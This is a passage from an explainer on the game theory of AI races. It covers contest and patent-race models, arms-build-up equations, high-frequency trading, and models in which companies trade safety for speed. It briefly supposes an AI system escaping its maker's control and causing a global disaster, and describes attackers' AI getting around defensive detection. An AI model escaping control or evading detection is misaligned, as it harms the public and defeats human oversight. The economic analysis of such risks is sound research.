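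A patent race adds time to the contest. Each company's research gives it some chance per month of making the discovery, and the first to make it takes the prize. If that chance is proportional to spending, North's probability of being first is x/(x + y), which is Tullock's formula.

In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each company makes a single investment at the start of a race to make a discovery. When there are more rivals, each company invests less, but the discovery still arrives sooner on average. Together, the companies invest more than is best for society, because each counts a prize taken from a rival as a gain.

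In Loury's model, companies can't react to each other's progress. Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and colleagues (1983) let them do so in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*. Suppose progress is certain and visible, and North is one day ahead. North can match any effort South makes and still finish first, so South drops out to avoid wasting money, and North can then work at a comfortable pace. A tiny lead is enough to end such a race. But if the follower has some way to leap ahead, it stays in while the gap is small.

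Real research is uncertain, so a follower always has some chance. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Harris and Vickers found that the leader tries harder than the follower, and that both try harder as the gap closes. To see why, suppose the $36 billion prize goes to the first company with two breakthroughs, and the companies compete for each breakthrough in a separate Tullock contest.

| Breakthroughs so far, North–South | North spends ($ billion) | South spends ($ billion) | North's chance of the next |
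|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 50% |
| 1–0 | 5.1 | 1.7 | 75% |
| 1–1 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 50% |

At 1–1, the next breakthrough wins the prize, so each side spends $9 billion and nets $9 billion on average, as in a single contest. At 1–0, North will either win $36 billion or drop back to 1–1, which is worth $9 billion, so it has $27 billion at stake. South can at best reach 1–1, so it has $9 billion at stake. Corchón's formula for players with unequal stakes gives the spending in the table. Losing one breakthrough discourages South, and North can protect its lead for less than it spent to gain it. Over the whole race, the two spend an average of $23.1 billion between them, or 64% of the prize, compared with half in a single contest.

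The record on Epoch's index has passed between companies every three or four months, so the leading AI companies are nearly level, which is when these models predict the heaviest spending. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) builds on both patent races and contests to model AI companies. In its main example, each company's share of a prize depends, as in a Tullock contest, on how advanced its technology is compared with its rival's. The company in second place still earns something, so it has less reason to give up than a follower in a patent race.

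### Richardson's model of an arms build-up

The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson described an arms build-up between two states with a pair of equations, in which x and y are the two sides' stocks of arms:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of each equation is how fast one side's stock of arms grows. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, while a and b measure how much the cost of maintaining a large stock slows its growth. The terms g and h stand for grievances or ambitions, which drive spending even if the other side is unarmed.

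If ab is greater than kl, meaning that restraint from cost outweighs the reaction to the rival, the stocks settle at fixed levels. If kl is greater and both sides have grievances, the stocks grow without limit, at least until something outside the model stops them.

Suppose a and b are 2, k and l are 1, and g and h are 10. Both stocks then settle at 10. If North alone becomes more responsive and k rises to 1.5, North's stock settles at 14 and South's at 12. If l also rises to 1.5, both stocks settle at 20, so the two sides are level again but each has twice as many arms as at the start. If the reaction coefficients k and l are both 2 or more, the stocks never settle.

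This resembles the example of the doubled dollar, but Richardson's states don't choose best responses. He said the equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. A government that understood the model might react less, or negotiate. To predict whether American and Chinese spending on AI will level off, someone would have to estimate the coefficients, which may change with each election or military crisis.

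### A speed race that researchers have measured

High-frequency trading firms offer unusually good evidence because exchanges record their actions to the millionth of a second. When the price of a share-index future rises in Chicago, a fund in New York that tracks the same index is briefly too cheap. The first firm to buy the fund and sell the future makes the profit, and slightly slower firms get nothing.

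In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied arbitrage between S&P 500 futures in Chicago and an S&P 500 fund in New York from 2005 to 2011. The median arbitrage opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the median profit on each one hardly changed, and total profits averaged about $75 million a year. Faster equipment changed which firms could win the profit but didn't reduce it. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between the two cities, which cut a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Once a firm's rivals used the cable, the firm had to use it too.

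Ordinary trading records omit the losers of such races. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, therefore used London Stock Exchange messages that include failed attempts. They found about one race a minute for each of the largest British shares, typically lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. Races made up about a fifth of trading volume, and around $5 billion a year was at stake in stock markets worldwide.

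The $5 billion is an estimate of the prize. The studies don't show how much of it the firms spend on cables, radio links and engineers, so they don't measure rent dissipation directly. They do show that the prize can persist through years of technical progress, which gives firms a reason to keep spending. Other investors pay for the prize through worse prices. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%.

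In AI, as in this market, rivals quickly erase each other's advantages. But a saved millisecond has little value to anyone except the firm that saved it, while a better AI model can do more work for customers.

### When adoption by both sides does not cancel

The doubled dollar cancels out because North and South use the technique for the same purpose. In computer security, by contrast, attackers and defenders want opposite things and use AI in different ways. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models this with a version of the Tullock contest. Attackers' AI strengthens attacks and also makes the defender's AI less effective, for example by finding ways around its detection systems.

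In Bono's formula, the probability of a successful break-in is

q = q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds)]

where q₀ is the probability before either side uses AI, and h is the factor by which AI strengthens attacks. The defender's investment is d, its effectiveness is δ, and s measures how much useful information the defender's systems collect. Attackers' investment raises h and lowers δ. In the table, invented numbers show what this does: q₀ is 20%, attackers' AI doubles h from 1 to 2, and the defender's AI adds 1 to the last bracket unless attackers weaken it by half.

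| Who uses AI | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 20% |
| Defender only | 11% |
| Attacker only | 33% |
| Both, if attackers can't weaken the defence | 20% |
| Both, if attackers weaken the defence by half | 25% |

The two sides' AI would cancel exactly if the defender's were not weakened. Because it is, the defender is worse off after both sides adopt AI than before either did. It still can't give up its AI, because the break-in rate would rise to 33%. The defender could come out ahead with different numbers. For example, if its AI added 3 instead of 1, the break-in rate would fall to about 17%, even if that AI also lost half its effectiveness.

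Bono compares the two sides with an arms race ratio, which is the effect of slightly more attacking AI divided by the effect of slightly more defensive AI. When the ratio is below 1, the defender gains more than the attacker from additional investment. The ratio rises as the defender invests, because attackers gain more from weakening a large defence than a small one.

The ratio also depends on how many systems the defender has to protect, and on whether a warning from one helps protect the others. A ratio of 0.5 for a single system favours the defender, but it rises to 5 if the defender has to divide a fixed capacity for handling warnings among ten systems that share nothing. If every system can fully use the others' warnings, the ratio returns to 0.5. With half as much sharing, it is 0.91. A defender may therefore gain more by connecting its systems than by buying better AI for each.

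Several organisations could share warnings in the same way, but each would pay the full cost of its contribution and receive only part of the benefit. Bono argues that they will share too little and spend too much on private defences, some of which only divert attackers to other organisations. He derives his results for a single defender mathematically, but not this argument about many defenders, and he has no data to estimate the coefficients. In his model, AI could favour one side even if attackers and defenders adopt it equally, but he doesn't establish which side it favours in practice. A software company that takes months to install fixes is probably more exposed than one that takes hours.

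### What this means for spending on AI

Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to chips and servers, nearly thirteen times its annual revenue at the pace of the first half of 2026. The contest models offer one way to estimate the prize that would justify this spending. With two equal companies, each spends a quarter of the prize, so $417 billion implies a prize of about $1.7 trillion. With five, each spends 16%, which implies $2.6 trillion. The prize would have to be far larger than today's market, although Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold in a year.

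These figures are rough. The real companies aren't equal, Anthropic has yet to pay all of the $417 billion it has committed, and the calculation assumes that Anthropic knows its rivals' spending and responds well to it. The largest objection is that the calculation treats all the money as spending on competition. Anthropic also uses its servers to answer customers' questions and write their software, and it would need many of those servers even if it had no competitors.

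Corchón's survey covers contests in which spending makes the prize larger. Suppose every dollar that North or South spends adds 50 cents to the original prize of $36 billion. Spending now partly pays for itself, so each company spends $18 billion instead of $9 billion. The prize grows to $54 billion, and each company collects $27 billion on average. The companies have built something useful, but each still nets $9 billion because competition uses up the additional revenue. If the same is true of AI, Anthropic's spending implies an original prize half as large, about $0.8 trillion for two equals.

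Customers can gain a lot from this competition. The price of AI text processing has fallen 97% since the end of 2024, so much of the money the companies fail to keep has gone to the people who use their models. A price cut transfers money from a company to its customers, but a year that an engineer spends duplicating a rival's secret work is a loss to society. Corchón makes the same distinction, arguing that a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would stop a contest that produces nothing but might subsidise one that produces research.

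Losses would be larger if the race ended in a lasting monopoly. In Corchón's simplest example, a monopolist's high price destroys a quarter of the value that its market could create. If companies have also spent the entire future monopoly profit on useless efforts to win it, the loss rises to three quarters. The loss would be smaller if some of that spending produced useful research, or if the winner soon faced new competitors.

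It is hard to say how much AI spending is of each kind, since the same chips can serve customers one day and train a new model the next. One test is whether a company would still want to spend the money if its rivals cancelled the same spending. Servers for paying customers would mostly pass. A training run brought forward by two months to regain first place might not, even though customers would get a better model sooner. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old, so the company can't safely skip such a run while its rivals continue.

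## How competition trades safety for speed

Rivals can give up safety as well as money to get ahead. A company can test a new model for two months instead of three, or move engineers from safety research to work on capabilities. This has few immediate downsides for the company, and if something goes wrong, other people bear much of the harm. Researchers who have modelled this choice disagree about whether a race becomes more dangerous when it has more competitors, when the competitors are level, or when they know more about each other.

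### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

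A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Capability matters more when its maximum, µ, is larger. A team that drops every precaution adds only one point to its score, so the most capable team usually wins if µ is 10, but a reckless team can often beat a more capable one if µ is 1.

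If North and South compete with µ = 2 and e = 1, and North's capability is 1.5 and South's is 1.2, the danger depends on what the two sides know.

If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, each expects to win half the time. Lowering safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth es more than losing, so the team gains εes/µ. It also loses ε/2, because it would have won half the time anyway, and each of those wins is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(2e), or µ/(en) with n teams. Here that gives s = 1, so both teams take every precaution, North wins, and there is no disaster.

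If each team knows only its own capability x, its equilibrium safety level is x/(en − e + 1), which here is x/2, so North chooses 0.75 and South 0.6. North wins 0.75 to 0.6, with a 25% risk of disaster.

If both capabilities are public, North can see that South could reach a score of 1.2 by dropping all its precautions. To stay ahead, North has to cut its own safety to about 0.3, which raises the risk to 70%. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If South's capability were only 0.3, North could take every precaution and still win. Public knowledge therefore raises the risk when the teams are close in capability and lowers it when they are far apart.

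The table gives the average risk of disaster from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for e = 1.

| Teams | Maximum capability µ | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Risk falls as capability matters more, because a team then gains less by cutting corners. Going from two teams to five usually raises the risk, but lowers it when µ, the relative importance of capability, is 10 and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which is less likely with five teams. When capabilities are public, the risk comes from having a second-place team close behind the leader, which is more likely with five.

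Lower enmity always reduces the risk. With two teams and µ = 2, cutting enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 33% to 19% if capabilities are private, and from 42% to 23% if they are public. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. Public capabilities are riskier than private ones in these examples, but they are safer when µ and e are both 0.5, where the risk is 67% with public capabilities and 78% with private ones.

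Armstrong and colleagues thought the case in which nobody knows anything was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when people knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Today independent groups publish comparisons of the main companies' models, and the leading models perform almost equally well. This situation is closer to the most dangerous case in the paper's model.

But in this model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give a state with a lower score a chance of winning that shrinks as the gap between the two scores grows. When a small lead matters less to the outcome, a state gains less by cutting corners to get one. In their example with strong enmity, public information is more dangerous than private information only if a lead of 0.1 wins at least about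 65% of the time. Below that, public information makes the race safer. They also find that risk rises if the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, because each side then gets less safety from its own precautions.

The Cold War offers examples of both effects. In 1957 the American air force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, so accurate information might have calmed the race. But when the Americans learned from the public launch of the satellite Sputnik that they were slightly behind, they sped up. Emery-Xu and colleagues give one historical case for each combination of information and distance, which illustrates their argument but doesn't test it.

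### Why companies may race towards something they expect to regret

Several AI executives have warned that their technology could be catastrophic while spending billions to build it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) show how the warnings and the spending can be consistent. In their model, companies compete to be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" if it wins. If the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

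In the model, each company expects to gain from the arrival of AGI if the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, they all still race, even though each expects to lose.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Success is worth $100 billion to the company that reaches AGI first, and doom costs every company $100 billion, including any that stayed out of the race. A company that puts all its resources into speed reaches AGI at a rate of 10% a year, and one that puts in half reaches it at 5%. If a company wins, the chance of doom equals the share of its resources that it put into speed. The companies discount future gains and losses by 10% a year.

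| Companies | Risk of doom when AGI arrives | Average payoff to each at that point | Risk of doom if all have ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | $14 billion | 21% |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| 5 | 27% | −$12 billion | 28% |

With five companies, each has a one-in-five chance of being first but suffers from doom whoever causes it. A company that dropped out would do even worse, because the remaining four would still cause doom 26% of the time, costing it $26 billion on average, and it would have no chance of the prize. Dziuda gives the same reason for racing in an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches.

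The last column shows why extra resources can raise or lower risk. A careful company lets the race run a little longer. If it expects to gain from AGI, extra resources bring the gain closer and make a continuing race more valuable, so it has more reason to take its time. If it expects to lose, they bring the loss closer, so it has less reason to hold back. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that in their model, too, more resources per company always speed up AGI, while their effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number. Limits on computing power could therefore make a race between two companies more dangerous.

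*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidies for careful companies don't reliably improve safety unless those companies care much more about safety than their competitors do.

If one company credibly commits to slowing down, its rivals should slow down too. A company wants to win partly to stop a careless rival from winning, so it has less reason to race against a careful one. In the example with two companies, suppose South binds itself to put 10% of its resources into speed instead of 24%. North then does best by cutting its own share from 24% to 23%, a cut so small that South ends up worse off than before. If South instead cuts its share by only one percentage point, both companies gain slightly. South has to bind itself because once North has slowed down, South would do better by speeding up again.

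Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider mergers, limits on resources, and a public AI project that puts safety first, each of which can help in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, while a cautious public project could encourage private companies to be more careful. The model covers only speed and safety, so a government that approved mergers on these grounds would also have to consider the higher prices and concentrated power that could result.

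The researchers add that companies may support common rules out of self-interest, because a rule that binds everyone relieves each company of the pressure to keep up.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which companies deploy as quickly as possible even though they expect to lose money on average. It concludes that nations would race even if a shared disaster could kill everyone. This stronger conclusion depends on assuming that the country that comes second is certainly doomed. A country that thought it could survive in second place might prefer to wait.

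### When the player behind takes the bigger risk

A follower in a patent race may give up when it falls too far behind. If the technology is dangerous to use before anyone fully understands it, the follower may also gamble on an early release. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e, and a disaster is worth −1.

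In a simplified example, a state values winning at 0, losing at −0.6 and a disaster at −1. It is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 50% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster and a 39% chance of losing. Deploying gives it −0.11 − 0.39 × 0.6, or about −0.34 on average, so it gambles. If losing were worth only −0.1, deploying would give it about −0.15 and it would wait. Even with losing at −0.6, it would wait if its technology were so weak that it had only a 5% chance of winning. A state that is behind is therefore dangerous when it hates to lose and has a fair chance of winning by cutting corners.

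If that laggard catches up, it may become more careful. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, deploying at the limit of one's knowledge carries an 11% risk of disaster, while deploying one step below it carries a 1% risk. A state that has caught up can deploy a system as capable as the one it would have gambled on before, but at the lower risk. When enmity is high and the laggard is capable, a level race is therefore safer than one with a clear leader. The leader may also deploy early to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster. With less enmity or a weaker laggard, the laggard stays out of the race, and the danger grows as it catches up.

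The result differs in Armstrong and colleagues' model because a state that is far ahead can take every precaution and still be certain to win. In Stafford and colleagues' model, no lead protects a state from a lucky gamble by its rival until one side has fully mastered the technology. Whether America's AI lead over China makes the race safer may depend on how well a slightly older system would work if China rushed to deploy it.

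Safety research can also lead to faster deployment. In another of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with fairly low enmity, the risk of disaster from deploying the most powerful version starts above 20%. The states wait while one is ahead, and if they become level, they deploy a weaker version with a 5% risk. If research lowers the risk of the most powerful version to 16%, they deploy it at every stage. The technology is safer, but a disaster is more likely because the states no longer wait or use the weaker version.

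Economists call this risk compensation. It doesn't make all safety research harmful, because once states would deploy the most powerful version anyway, every further safety improvement reduces the danger. States reach that point sooner when the enmity between them is strong. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back small safety advances until they have larger ones to share. That would be difficult in practice, since researchers would have to know in advance how much risk rival states will accept. In the meantime, states already deploying the technology would go without the smaller improvements.

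Racing also leaves less time for research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that when capabilities advance faster, researchers have a shorter period to study systems at each level of capability before the next arrives. A company could therefore double its safety budget and still know less about each new model than it did about earlier ones.

### Letting a rival go first

A company that isn't sure whether its product is safe might prefer to see what happens when another company releases a similar one. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two companies that can release their products now or test them for a period first. A release reveals whether the product is safe, and the company can withdraw an unsafe one. If one company releases first and its product is safe, it keeps more than half the market after the other enters.

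Suppose two companies compete in a market worth $10 billion a period if their products are safe, while an unsafe product costs its maker $20 billion. The products share the same flaws, and there is a 40% chance that they are unsafe. A company that releases alone now loses an average of $2 billion in the first period. If both wait for a test that always detects danger, each earns an average of $3 billion. If both release now, they share the first period's profits and losses, and each earns an average of $2 billion over the two periods. The table shows what happens if only one releases now.

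| Market share an early company keeps | Early company earns | Waiting rival earns | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $3.4 billion | $0.6 billion | Both release now |
| 70% | $2.2 billion | $1.8 billion | Both release now, or both wait |
| 60% | $1.6 billion | $2.4 billion | Both wait |

If the first company to release gets a 90% share, each releases early whatever the other does, and both earn less than if they had waited. At 70%, each releases early only if it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by the fear of missing out. At 60%, both wait because being first isn't worth the risk.

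Now suppose the test detects an unsafe product only 60% of the time and an early company keeps 60% of the market. If both companies wait, they may still release something dangerous, and each earns $0.4 billion on average. If one releases immediately while the other waits, the first earns $1.6 billion and the second learns from the result and earns $2.4 billion. Each company prefers that the other go first, and in equilibrium exactly one does. When the danger is somewhat greater, neither goes first, even if both would earn more by releasing together.

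Competition can therefore cause too much delay as well as too much haste, at least from the companies' point of view. With good tests, similar products make haste more likely. Two similar products are more likely to both be safe, so a company that waits is more likely to face an established rival. If the flaws in the two products were independent, the companies in the first row of the table might both wait.

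Choi and colleagues also calculate how much of the harm from an unsafe product a company should pay for. If a safe product benefits customers as much as it benefits the company, the company should pay for half of the harm, because it receives only half of the benefit. This gives the two companies together the right incentive, but each may still hurry to get ahead of the other. They therefore also consider reducing the advantage of being first, or regulating releases directly.

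### How much depends on the assumptions

A company has an incentive to let a rival go first only if it can survive the rival's mistake and learn from it. Choi and colleagues assume that withdrawing an unsafe product stops the harm. This is reasonable for an AI model that gives bad medical advice, since its maker can take it offline and competitors can check their own models. If a system escaped its maker's control and caused a global disaster, competitors would have no later chance to apply the lesson. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study disasters of that kind, so the companies in their analysis can't benefit from letting a rival go first.

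The models also differ in what the players know about the danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams know exactly how much each precaution reduces the risk and disagree only about who should win. Real companies may also disagree about the risk. If several of them consider releasing the same kind of system, the one that most underestimates the danger may go first. Better tests of the danger could then make a race safer even if nobody's goals changed.

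In Armstrong and colleagues' game, teams choose their safety level only once, so they can't reward a cautious rival or punish a reckless one. In Stafford and colleagues' game, states choose again each period, but their strategies depend only on how much each side knows about the technology, so they don't respond to a rival's past caution either. AI companies release models several times a year, so they have more chances to respond to each other.

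Perhaps the most questionable assumption is that safety always slows development. Customers don't want a model that invents facts or leaks their data, so work on these problems can win sales. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of Armstrong and colleagues' work, raised the general objection that developers need some kinds of safety for their products to work at all. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also argues that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on quality, and predicts that fierce competition will encourage companies to prevent many kinds of accident.

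Armstrong and colleagues' model can include this objection. Suppose customers reward safety enough to offset half of the score a team loses by being safe, so that its score is c − s/2 instead of c − s. Teams then rank as they would if every capability had doubled and safety still lowered the score by the full s. For two teams with µ = 1, e = 1 and public capabilities, this lowers the risk of disaster from 67% to 42%. If customers offset the whole loss, teams would have no reason to skimp on safety.

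But customers pay for safety that they can notice and that protects them. A company that stops its model from making up facts may sell more subscriptions. If it spends a month checking whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon and finds nothing, its customers see no difference and its rivals gain a month. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that companies neglect research on rare catastrophes, and points to reports that leading developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of recommendation algorithms, which spread addictive content despite competition.

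## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

In several models of the tradeoff between safety and speed, all competitors would do better if they slowed down together, but none gains by slowing down alone. People often call this a prisoner's dilemma and conclude that no agreement to slow down would last. But a modest change in the payoffs produces a game in which each side prefers to pause if the other does. Which game AI developers are playing depends mainly on how bad a disaster would be and how much each side's racing adds to the risk of one.

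### Three games with two choices each

In a two-player model of the AI race, each player chooses either to cooperate by pausing or to defect by racing. If both cooperate, each gets R, the reward. If both defect, each gets P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the other gets S, the sucker's payoff. The order of these four payoffs determines whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a different game.

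| Game | Order of payoffs | Equilibria in definite choices |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Both defect |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | One defects and the other cooperates |

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if they betray each other.

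*Towards Logically Sound Natural Language Reasoning with Logic-Enhanced Language Model Agents* (2024) gives a version of the stag hunt in which two hunters who hunt a stag together get 5 each. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other catches a hare worth 3. Neither hunter gains by deserting a partner who is hunting the stag, but a hunter who expects the other to chase hares should chase them too.

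In chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each would most like to keep going while the other swerves, but a crash is the worst result for both. A driver who is sure the other won't swerve should therefore swerve, which gives each driver a reason to convince the other that swerving is impossible for them.

The same two countries can face different games at different times. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, compares building nuclear weapons with using them. Suppose a country pays 1 to build the weapons and can then take 2 from a rival that has none. Each country gets 1 if it alone builds (T), 0 if neither builds (R), −1 if both build (P) and −2 if only its rival builds (S), which makes a prisoner's dilemma. Once both countries have weapons that can survive an attack, whoever strikes first suffers retaliation. In the essay's example, each country then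 gets 0 if neither strikes (R), −2 if it alone strikes (T), −4 if both strike (P) and −5 if only its rival strikes (S). This is a stag hunt, in which neither country wants to strike unless it expects the other to.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as a prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship as chicken, and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. These are reasonable first guesses, but a capability race can be any of the three games, depending on how each side values the possible outcomes.

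### How the cost of a disaster changes the game

Suppose North and South each choose whether to race to build a powerful AI system or to pause. Winning the race is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and if both pause, each gets 0.5. If there is a disaster, each side loses C, whoever caused it, and there is no prize to win. The chance of a disaster is 20% if one side races and 30% if both do. All the numbers are invented. The table shows North's average payoff.

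| | South: pauses | South: races |
|---|---|---|
| **North: pauses** | 0.5 | −0.2C |
| **North: races** | 0.8 − 0.2C | 0.35 − 0.3C |

If North races alone, it wins 80% of the time and suffers a disaster 20% of the time. If South races alone, North can't win but still bears its share of the risk. If both race, they avoid disaster 70% of the time and split the prize, so on average each gains 0.35 from the prize and loses 0.3C from disaster.

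When South pauses, North gains by racing if 0.8 − 0.2C is greater than 0.5, or C is below 1.5. When South races, North gains by racing if 0.35 − 0.3C is greater than −0.2C, or C is below 3.5. These two thresholds divide the possible values of C into three ranges.

| Cost of a disaster, C | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.4 | Stag hunt |
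| 5 | −0.2 | 0.5 | −1.15 | −1.0 | Pausing is dominant |

If a disaster is only as bad as winning is good, North races whatever South does. If it is twice as bad, North wants to do the same as South. If it is five times as bad, North pauses even when South races. In that last case, joining the race would gain North a share of the prize worth 0.35 but raise the risk of disaster by ten percentage points, an expected loss of 0.5.

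No value of C turns this table into chicken. But if two racers caused a disaster 60% of the time instead of 30%, a C of 1 would make it chicken. Each side would get −0.4 if both raced and −0.2 if it paused while the other raced, but it would still get 0.6 by racing alone.

So far, a pause has had no downside for the players, but a real one would delay new medicines and other benefits of AI. If a shared pause is worth only 0.2 to each side, C has to be above 3, instead of 1.5, for pausing together to be an equilibrium. If C is below 0.5, both sides prefer a race to a pause. Game theorists call this game deadlock, and neither side would gain from an agreement to pause.

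A game can look like deadlock in the short run and still be a dilemma overall. In the laboratory game from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe developers earn 2 each per round, while two safe ones earn 1 each. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and its rival earns 0.6. But the risk from unsafe choices accumulates. If that risk can rise above about 13% by the end, both developers do better if they both stay safe throughout, even though unsafe development earns more in every round. A company that looks only one quarter ahead could therefore mistake a dilemma for a race that benefits everyone.

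### When a second racer adds no risk

Now suppose the chance of a disaster is 30% whether one side races or both do. If South races, North gets 0.35 − 0.3C by racing and −0.3C by pausing. Racing is better by 0.35 however large C is, because North faces the same risk either way. If South pauses, North can remove the risk by pausing too, and it does better to pause if C is above about 0.67. So even when C is large, each side does better by pausing only if the other side pauses too.

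RAND's model of two countries racing to artificial general intelligence has this structure. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that the first country to succeed gets A and the other gets B. Each can develop AI at a normal speed or accelerate by neglecting precautions. If either accelerates, both lose c when the technology arrives. If only one accelerates, the other still finishes first with probability x, which is less than one half.

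Accelerating alone raises a country's average share of the gains by (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this increase is greater than the cost, c, and a stag hunt if it is less. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%, accelerating alone gains a country 2 before the cost.

| Shared cost c | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
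| 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Stag hunt |
| 100 | −92 | 6 | −94 | −96 | Stag hunt |

The race is a prisoner's dilemma only for some payoffs, despite the report's title. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China are in one if both believe the benefits of being first outweigh the risks. But even at a cost of 100, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too.

Abraham and colleagues also consider what the countries earn before the technology arrives. Suppose c is 1, so that accelerating alone brings a net gain of 1 when the technology arrives. If it has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the countries can expect nine years of earnings before it does. If normal development earns a country over 0.11 a year more than accelerating alone would, the extra earnings outweigh the later gain, and mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. However, most of Anthropic's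 revenue comes from its newest models, so a company that releases faster probably earns more in the meantime as well.

The August essay has different payoffs but reaches a similar result. If neither side builds the technology, both get 0. If one or both do, there is a disaster with probability q, and each side loses D. Otherwise, the winner gains W and the loser loses W. The expected payoff from racing alone is therefore (1 − q)W − qD. If q is greater than W/(W + D), this is negative and the game is a stag hunt. If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%.

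The essay is a reply to Hunter Ash, who claimed that a pause would make strategic sense only if the chance of disaster were well above 50%. His claim holds only if a disaster is no worse than winning is good. According to the essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and xAI's founder Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. If they also think a disaster would be more than nine times as bad as winning is good, a pause that both sides could trust would be in their own interest. A commenter objected that winning might be as good as a disaster is bad, since the winner could shape the whole future.

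*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the most pessimistic conclusion from the same feature. Its author, David Tan, studies a player's decision whether to deploy the technology before its rival does. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π, the system is safe and the first player gets a prize V. If it is unsafe, both players lose D. In the simplest case, the second player gets nothing from a safe system.

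Suppose V is 25, π is 80%, I is 10 and D is 100. The first player gets 20 − 10 − 20 = −10 on average, and the second gets −20. Both expect to lose, but the first player loses less, so each tries to deploy before the other. If D rises to 1,000, the first player gets −190 and the second −200. The advantage of being first is still 10, because both payoffs include the same expected loss from the disaster.

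Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes for which players deploy at an expected loss. It runs from 12.5 to 37.5 when D, the harm from a disaster, is 100, and from 12.5 to 262.5 when D is 1,000. A worse disaster widens the region but doesn't change the prize at which players start to deploy.

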